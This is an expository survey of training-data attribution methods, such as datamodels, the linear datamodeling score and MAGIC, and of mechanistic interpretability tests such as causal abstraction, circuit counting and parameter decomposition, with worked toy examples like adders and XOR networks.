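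Leave-one-out scores and influence functions give duplicate training examples identical scores, which Zhang and colleagues consider a limitation. They prefer TracIn in this respect, which adds up the similarity between the training and test examples' gradients over the steps of training. If the network learns a fact from the first copy it sees, it has little left to learn from the second, and TracIn can give the second a lower score. Identical scores are still correct for predicting the effect of retraining without one of the copies, because the network would learn the fact from the second copy if the first were missing.

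### Datamodels and the linear datamodeling score

Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022. They trained networks on many random subsets of the data, recorded an output of each, usually the margin, and fitted the regression

$$f(x) \approx \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the subset includes example $i$ and 0 if it does not. COAR does the same with components, but here every observation costs a training run, and Saunshi and colleagues put the number of runs in the original work at around a million. As with COAR, the coefficients depend on how much the random subsets leave out. TRAK, a cheaper method, estimates similar coefficients from gradients.

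Researchers use the linear datamodeling score (LDS) to test any method whose scores can be summed. They remove a random part of the training data, often 1%, retrain the network and record the new output. They also predict that output by summing the scores of the removed examples. After several hundred repetitions, they compare only the rankings of the predicted and actual outputs, using Spearman correlation, and average the result over a set of test examples. A perfect ranking gives an LDS of 1, and random guesses give about 0.

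This test scores only the ranking of predictions, so a method can do well even if its predictions are the wrong size. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to show them on the same graph as the true losses. Like random ablation, the test also barely detects redundancy, because a random 1% of the data includes both Curie documents only about once in 10,000 draws.

### What a datamodel leaves unexplained

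Saunshi and colleagues worked out exactly what the regression captures. They assume that each example enters the training set independently with probability $p$, and they average the output over random seeds. The output is then a function of independent on/off variables, and harmonic analysis splits it into one term for every group $S$ of examples:

$$f(x) = \sum_S \hat f_S \prod_{i \in S} \frac{x_i - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

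This is functional ANOVA with training examples as the variables. The best datamodel uses only the constant and single-example terms. Its weight for example $i$ is $\hat f_{\{i\}}/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is also the average change in output from adding that example to a random training set. The squared coefficients of all larger groups add up to the squared error that no linear formula can remove.

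One can estimate the remainder without fitting the datamodel. The experimenter draws pairs of training sets that partly overlap. For each example, the second set copies the first set's choice with probability $\rho$ and otherwise chooses afresh. The average product of the two networks' outputs is

$$h(\rho) = B_0 + B_1\rho + B_2\rho^2 + \cdots,$$

where $B_i$ is the sum of the squared coefficients for groups of $i$ examples. For the two Curie documents with $p = 1/2$, and an output of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise, $h$ is 36/64 at $\rho = 0$, 41/64 at $\rho = 1/2$ and 48/64 at $\rho = 1$. The only quadratic through these points has $B_0 = 9/16$, $B_1 = 2/16$ and $B_2 = 1/16$, so the remainder is 1/16. With more examples the curve has more terms, and fitting a quadratic gives an approximation. The number of training runs needed depends on the desired accuracy but not on the size of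 the dataset.

Saunshi and colleagues estimated a remainder below a tenth of the total for almost half of 1,000 test examples. However, their total includes $B_0$, the squared mean of the output, which doesn't measure variation. By this measure, the Curie documents leave a remainder of only 8% (1/16 out of 12/16), although their interaction accounts for a third of the variance. Including $B_0$ may also partly explain why the linear fit looked best on examples that the networks got confidently right or wrong. The margins on those examples are far from zero, which makes $B_0$ large.

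### Removing groups of examples

Suppose again that each Curie document is in the training set half the time. Deleting one of them changes the answer only if it is present and the other is absent, which happens a quarter of the time. Deleting both changes the answer whenever at least one is present, which happens three quarters of the time. The two individual effects add up to a half, and the remaining quarter of the joint effect comes from the pair's own coefficient.

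The gap can be far larger. Suppose a network classifies a photograph correctly only if it was trained on at least 6 of 11 related photographs, each of which has a 90% chance of being in the training set. Deleting one of them changes the outcome about 0.13% of the time, so the effects of six single deletions add up to 0.8%, but deleting those six together changes the outcome more than 99.9% of the time. Saunshi and colleagues prove that, for thresholds like this, the gap can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

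Experiments had nevertheless found that the effect of removing a group often follows the sum of its members' separate effects. One reason may be the choice of which output to measure. If the probability of the right label follows an S-shaped curve as the number of related examples rises, its log-odds can follow a straight line. In the model that Saunshi and colleagues use, effects therefore add up exactly for the log-odds but not for the probability. Datamodels use a closely related margin. Measuring the log-odds would not make the effects of the Curie documents add up if the second copy left the log-odds unchanged too.

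Additivity also makes it easy to choose the most influential group, since the best group of $k$ examples is simply the $k$ with the highest scores. This shortcut can fail when examples interact. Suppose that examples A and B together contribute 1 unit to the output, but either one alone would contribute just as much, while C and D contribute 0.3 each. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero, and the two highest scores belong to C and D, which together contribute only 0.6. Checking every pair in CIFAR-10 would take about 1.25 billion training runs. Second-order influence functions partly address the problem, and Saunshi and colleagues cite work by Basu, You and Feizi in which they predicted better than first-order ones.

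Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on 130 million tokens, mostly from a dataset made for research on hazardous knowledge, and scored each token's effect on a biosecurity test. When they retrained the model without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, the test loss rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The highest-scoring tokens clearly affected the loss more than random ones did, but this comparison cannot show whether removing a different 10% would have raised it further.

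### Variation between training runs

Retraining changes a network even when the data stay the same, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. If $f$ is the output after retraining and $\hat f$ a prediction of it, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error as

$$E\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - E[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f),$$

where the averages are over random seeds. A better attribution method can reduce the first term but not the second.

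This noise can hide the effect of removing a single example. Suppose that an output has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds and that removing one example changes its mean by 0.001. An experimenter would need 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it for this change to be twice its standard error. Mlodozeniec and colleagues cite this noise to defend influence functions against the earlier criticism, arguing that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". A low correlation with one retrained network may only mean that the effect is small compared with the differences between seeds.

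Distributional training data attribution measures how removing an example changes the whole distribution of outputs across seeds. Suppose that a network's output is always 5, but that without a certain example it would be 4 or 6 with equal probability. Removing the example doesn't change the mean, so an ordinary influence score averaged over seeds would be zero. In a small regression task, removing the point with the largest effect on the whole distribution shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions much less certain. A different point had the largest effect on the mean. With handwritten digits, the method identified training images whose removal would reduce the variance between runs while barely changing the mean, and retraining confirmed this.

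The LDS measures only effects on the mean, so versions of it have been suggested for other features of the distribution. The LDS can be quite stable between seeds. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library, reports tests on two small image tasks with five training seeds and five collections of subsets. The error bars were small except for methods with scores near zero. But the LDS is averaged over many test examples, so it can be stable even if individual training examples change rank from run to run.

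### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the noise by holding the starting weights and the order of examples constant. They ask how one particular network would have turned out if only the data had been different. $\text{Var}(f)$ is then zero, so near-perfect predictions become possible.

Their method, MAGIC, calculates the derivative of an output with respect to every example's weight by working backwards through the training run. At each step, it records how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the final output. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, it adds up their derivatives and reverses the sign. MAGIC uses a technique from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, repeated the test with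 300 retrained networks for each share of data removed. The table shows MAGIC's LDS in both papers.

| Source | Network and training | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | |
| | Gemma-2B, instruction tuning | 0.97 | |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 (10 million parameters) on CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| | GPT-2-style model (92 million parameters), fine-tuned on short stories | 0.995 | 0.996 |

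Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared four methods using 400 retrained networks. MAGIC scored 0.98. SOURCE, which divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each, scored 0.39. EK-FAC scored 0.26, and TrackStar, which compresses the gradients to save space, scored 0.18. When the seed is fixed, a method also has to predict how that particular run would respond, which suits MAGIC. Methods designed to predict the average over seeds may be better at that task than these scores indicate.

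The language model results cover only fine-tuning, not what the models learned in pretraining. The method also requires smooth training, in which small changes to the examples' weights change the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to treat the network after a few hundred steps as the starting point, but this leaves the examples used in those steps without scores. The predictions can also get worse when more data is removed, as happened with ResNet-9, because the linear approximation becomes less accurate further from the original dataset.

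For each test example, the full calculation takes three to five times as much computation as training the network. Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by running the backward calculation on weighted combinations of test examples. They designed one version, MAGE, to reconstruct the table of all influences, and another, SPELL, to achieve a high LDS. With 100 combinations for 500 test images, MAGE recovered about 97% of the total squared influence but had an LDS of only 0.34, while SPELL recovered 38% and had an LDS of 0.45. The full calculation has an LDS of 0.91. The total squared influence gives most weight to test images with large influences, whereas the LDS counts every image equally. As with activations, the share of variation an approximation explains is a poor guide to how well it does a particular job.

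### Facts that many documents repeat

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the amount of repetition. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the training documents, so they knew which documents an attribution method should find.

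When one document stated each fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time, but when 50 documents stated each fact, fewer than 10% of them appeared in TRAK's top 50. The corresponding figures for EK-FAC were 70% and 45%. BM25, a search formula that compares only words, did well in both cases, partly because the functions had distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss. If the model assigns probability $p$ to the correct next token, the gradient of the usual loss, $-\log p$, is $1 - p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. At $p = 0.99$, it is 1% as large. The tokens that express a well-learned fact therefore contribute almost nothing, and averaging over the whole document dilutes them further with irrelevant ones. In one test of a simple gradient method, with 50 documents per fact and added distractors, the share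 of correct documents among the top 50 was 1%. The share rose to 35% with the negative log-odds, to 30% when only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens were counted, and to 100% with both changes.

Finding the documents that state a fact is different from predicting the effect of removing one. With 50 documents per fact, removing any single one may leave the answer unchanged, so an influence near zero could be correct for every document that a method is supposed to find on the benchmark. The change of loss was also useful beyond retrieval, improving the results of all three methods tested by up to 4.9 times on an existing benchmark that includes retraining.

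### What the network learned from an example

Suppose an exact calculation shows that removing one biography would lower the "Warsaw" logit by 2. The network may have learned from the biography where Curie was born, that "was born in" usually precedes a city, or that "Warsaw" is common in texts about Polish scientists. Any of these could produce the same score. An experimenter could distinguish them by changing the birthplace in the document to Kraków and retraining, but would first have to think of the possible explanations.

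Scores for single tokens help narrow down which parts of a training example influenced an output. Yu and colleagues caution, though, that such a score is a local gradient signal and doesn't measure the effect of deleting the token, because the activations at each position also carry information from earlier text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the examples that have influenced a model most so far need not be the best ones to show it next, and that attribution is distinctively valuable for learning why examples influence the model. A ranking of examples can help explain that influence but doesn't explain it on its own.

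The score also does not identify the components that carry what the network learned. The influence formula can use any differentiable output, including an activation inside the network, and *Concept Influence* (2026) includes the activations of an intermediate layer in its framework for data attribution. An analyst could therefore ask which examples made a particular neuron respond to Curie's name, but would still need to find out what later layers do with the neuron's signal. Yu and colleagues split the influence formula by layer, which has the same limitation. A layer's share estimates how much of the change in output comes through changes to that layer's weights, but those changes may affect the output only because of what other layers do with the result.

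## Different mechanisms with the same scores

People often want to infer from attribution scores how a network computes its output. This inference can fail even for a network that adds three numbers. Given 2, 3 and 4, one network might add 2 and 3 to get 5, then add 4. Another might add 3 and 4 to get 7, then add 2. Both output 9, and with zero as the reference, the inputs score 2, 3 and 4 in both networks. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any method that depends only on how the output varies with the inputs, such as Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, must give them the same scores.

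AND and OR also have equal shares of variance, but input-output data can tell them apart because their truth tables differ. The two adders have the same truth table, so an analyst has to examine their internals to distinguish them.

Scores for internal components do differ. In the first network, the unit that holds the partial sum contributes 5 and the third number contributes 4. In the second, the partial sum contributes 7 and the first number contributes 2. But you can't tell from a score of 5 that a unit added the first two numbers, because a unit that added 1 to the third number would also score 5 on this input.

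### Swapping an intermediate value

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two adders. It is activation patching with an extra step. Before copying a value from a second run into the first, the experimenter writes down an algorithm the network might be using and uses it to predict the output after the swap.

Suppose the first input is 2, 3, 4 and the second is 1, 5, 9. If the unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the swap replaces 5 with 6, and the output should be 6 + 4 = 10. If it holds the sum of the last two, the swap replaces 7 with 14, and the output should be 2 + 14 = 16. Some pairs of inputs can't distinguish the two hypotheses. With 4, 5, 6 as the second input, both predict 13, because the first and third numbers both rise by 2. Experimenters therefore test many pairs.

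A post from Stanford AI Lab uses a similar adder to explain causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the analyst can match each of the algorithm's variables with a unit or group of units, so that swapping the variable's value always has the same effect on the output as swapping the units' values. This matching is called an alignment. In the post's example, one of three hidden neurons might hold the sum of the first two numbers, another might hold the third number, and the last might do nothing.

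Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A network can answer every ordinary input correctly and still score low on this test. Analysts also have to propose the algorithm and the alignment themselves, and large networks have far too many possible alignments to try. The post suggests using attribution to narrow the search, for example by ruling out a neuron that contributes nothing.

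More than one algorithm can pass the test for the same network. Suppose that three hidden neurons copy the three numbers, and the output neuron adds them all at once. Replacing the first two neurons' values with their values from another input changes the output as the first adder's algorithm predicts. Doing the same to the last two neurons changes it as the second adder's algorithm predicts. Both algorithms are therefore causal abstractions of this network under different alignments, although no neuron holds a partial sum.

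### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods from neuroscience on a chip whose design they already knew, the MOS 6502. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Engineers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

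"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that removed one transistor at a time from a simulated processor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 each affected only one or two games. A researcher who didn't know the processor's design might conclude that some of these were specifically responsible for Donkey Kong.

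Jonas and Kording reject this conclusion because the transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. Suppose one transistor is needed to carry a 1 from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. Without it, a game that needs this carry while starting up will fail, but other games will start normally. More precise measurements would not have helped, because the removals were already exact and covered the whole chip.

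Students of electrical engineering learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and activates the circuits that carry it out, for example to add two stored numbers. They also learn that the adder consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. A list of the transistors that each game needs contains none of this. Recording the transistors' activity was no more informative. Jonas and Kording show five transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them was directly involved in setting it.

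Whole games are a poor test, and Jonas and Kording suggest the removals would have revealed more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Circuit studies of language models do something similar when they use prompts that isolate one behaviour. The parts of a trained network may also be more specialised than those of a processor, which runs whatever program is in memory.

Even for a narrow task, finding that a component matters does not establish what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a component has a causal effect, what role it plays, and how several roles depend on each other. Establishing such dependencies can require comparing several interventions. In one experiment on mice preparing to move, researchers briefly silenced a brain region in one hemisphere, and its normal activity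 quickly returned. When they silenced the region in both hemispheres, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Together, the results suggest that each hemisphere can maintain the activity and restore it in the other.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests leave only one explanation of a network. They trained networks small enough to check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

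They ran every possible sub-network of this network with everything else deleted, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. They then labelled each neuron in these circuits with a logic gate that fitted its activations. More than one gate can fit the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if the analyst counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", but an AND gate if the cut-off is 1.5. Each circuit had about 536 consistent sets of labels on average, for a total of more than 45,000 interpretations.

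They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that could represent each algorithm's variables. Both algorithms reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. The search found 159 perfect alignments in total, even after discarding those that another alignment already covered.

Networks with wider hidden layers had more explanations. As the width rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment.

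These totals probably exaggerate the number of different mechanisms. A circuit that works with or without a certain connection counts twice, and the same algorithm in different neurons counts as a separate explanation. On the other hand, the search for circuit interpretations left out logic gates spread across several neurons. The finding that two different algorithms fit one network perfectly is therefore more informative than the totals.

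XOR is also an easy test, because an explanation has to fit only four cases, apart from some random noise in the inputs. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline was not statistically significant beyond four gates.

The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that one extra neuron is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

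### Alignments that do the computing

An alignment map is a function that translates a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. Allowing more complicated maps makes causal abstraction even easier to satisfy. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm.

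The adder that copies its inputs shows how a map can make a false account pass. Suppose someone claims that the network multiplies the first two numbers, divides the product by the second number to recover the first, and then adds all three. The map computes the product from the first two activations. For inputs 2, 3, 4 the product is 6, and for 3, 4, 5 it is 12. If the experimenter swaps 12 into the first run, the claimed algorithm gives 12/3 + 3 + 4 = 11. The map translates this swap into setting the network's first neuron to 12/3 = 4, and the network outputs 4 + 3 + 4 = 11. The algorithm passes every such test as long as the second number is not zero, because the map does the multiplication and division that the network never does.

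Most studies use only linear maps, on the assumption that networks represent features linearly, and this restriction excludes the multiplication explanation. Without it, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for greater accuracy. Linear maps don't guarantee a single answer either, since both orders of addition fit the copying network and each partial sum is a linear function of its activations.

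### Finding the parts before scoring them

Most of these tests start from neurons or other parts that someone has already chosen. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find the parts first, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. It divides up the network's weights instead of its activations. Each weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum of simple pieces,

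$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta,$$

where each piece reads from one direction, $v_c$, and writes to another, $u_c$. The remainder $\Delta$ contains whatever the pieces miss, and training keeps it small.

At every token, a second network gives each piece an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c,$$

where $r_c$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a piece with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. The model's output should stay nearly the same whatever the values of $r_c$. Since nobody can test every combination, training uses some random ones and some that a search has selected to do as much damage as possible. The objective also favours having few important pieces at each token, and pieces that are important at few tokens.

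A method can rule out some misleading explanations by requiring the output to stay the same whichever combination of unimportant pieces is removed. Suppose one piece adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it, so the method has to treat both as important. The requirement also rules out a lookup table with a separate piece for every training example, because restoring the pieces for other examples would change the output.

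Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 weight matrices into pieces, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 had some importance at each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text using only the pieces, without the remainder. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

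| Pieces used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The important pieces therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour but lose most of what it learned late in training. The decomposition also fails under a more thorough search for a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough. They don't want complete robustness, because a search can exploit slight interference from pieces that normally hardly matter.

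Other results suggest that the method finds real structure. As the number of available pieces varied from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders, which approximate layers with a dictionary of learned features, used nearly all the extra capacity. The pieces also spanned attention heads. One pair of pieces made several heads attend to recent tokens, so scoring each head separately would have split a single operation among them.

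In a study of how the model closes brackets, the prompt was an opening angle bracket followed by "u", a comma and "v". A circuit of 14 pieces correctly predicted the closing bracket when all other pieces were deleted, but it failed completely when a search chose the strengths of those other pieces. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues counted had passed only the first, easier test.

Bushnaq and colleagues built a larger circuit that could withstand such a search. In the full model, removing its attention outputs in layer 1 at the last token reduced the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. The larger circuit reproduced this effect only when the search controlled the other pieces. When those pieces were absent, the same removal left the probability at about 1, which would have suggested that layer 1 was unnecessary.

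The method still doesn't yield a unique set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues ran it from different random starting points and matched each part with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts and 1 for identical ones. Redundancy could be one reason. If either of two parts is enough to produce an output, one run can label the first important and the second unimportant, while another run does the reverse.

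The method also assumes that the network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, and that a simple mechanism consists of rarely needed pieces, each with one reading direction and one writing direction. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of simplicity. The network that assigns the importances is far from simple itself, since its reported dimensions imply about 400 million weights in its main layers, roughly six times as many as in the whole language model.

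After finding the parts, Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to score the connections between them. They point out that the resulting graph shows how strongly one part influenced another but not how the second part's activity depends on the first's. The graph alone is therefore not enough to calculate the model's output, so even with better parts, the scores do not specify a mechanism.

### A unique mechanism or a useful description

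Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute over an automated method for finding alignments. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that the kind of intervention it uses can change the output through normally dormant pathways, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that the method's explanations still allowed people to predict and control the network. On this pragmatic view, several explanations can be acceptable if they are all useful for those purposes.

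If the purpose of an explanation is to control a model, it should be compared with methods that control the model without explaining it. Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece of a language model by hand so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They compared this with LoRA, a standard way of training a small adjustment to a model's weights. With 947 examples, LoRA better balanced the intended change against side effects. With ten examples, it did better than the hand edit on nearby text but worse on text in general. They had chosen a task that favoured the hand edit, because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to emoticons. An explanation may still be useful when there are few examples to train on, or when someone needs to understand what an edit does.

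To identify a unique mechanism, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving out any component. They also accept that uniqueness may be unattainable, and note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have a range of equally faithful decompositions. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same at a higher level, since studies have found similar algorithms at different stages of training and in models of different sizes, even when different components carry them out.

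Having more than one explanation is sometimes harmless, as with the adder that copies its inputs. Both orders of addition correctly predict the effects of the swaps they describe, and the more detailed account, that the network adds all three numbers at once, explains why. But each of the two adders that compute a partial sum uses only one order. Doubling the output of the unit that holds the partial sum gives 2 × 5 + 4 = 14 in the first network and 2 + 2 × 7 = 16 in the second. Changing only the inputs can't show which order a network uses, because both orders predict the same outputs.
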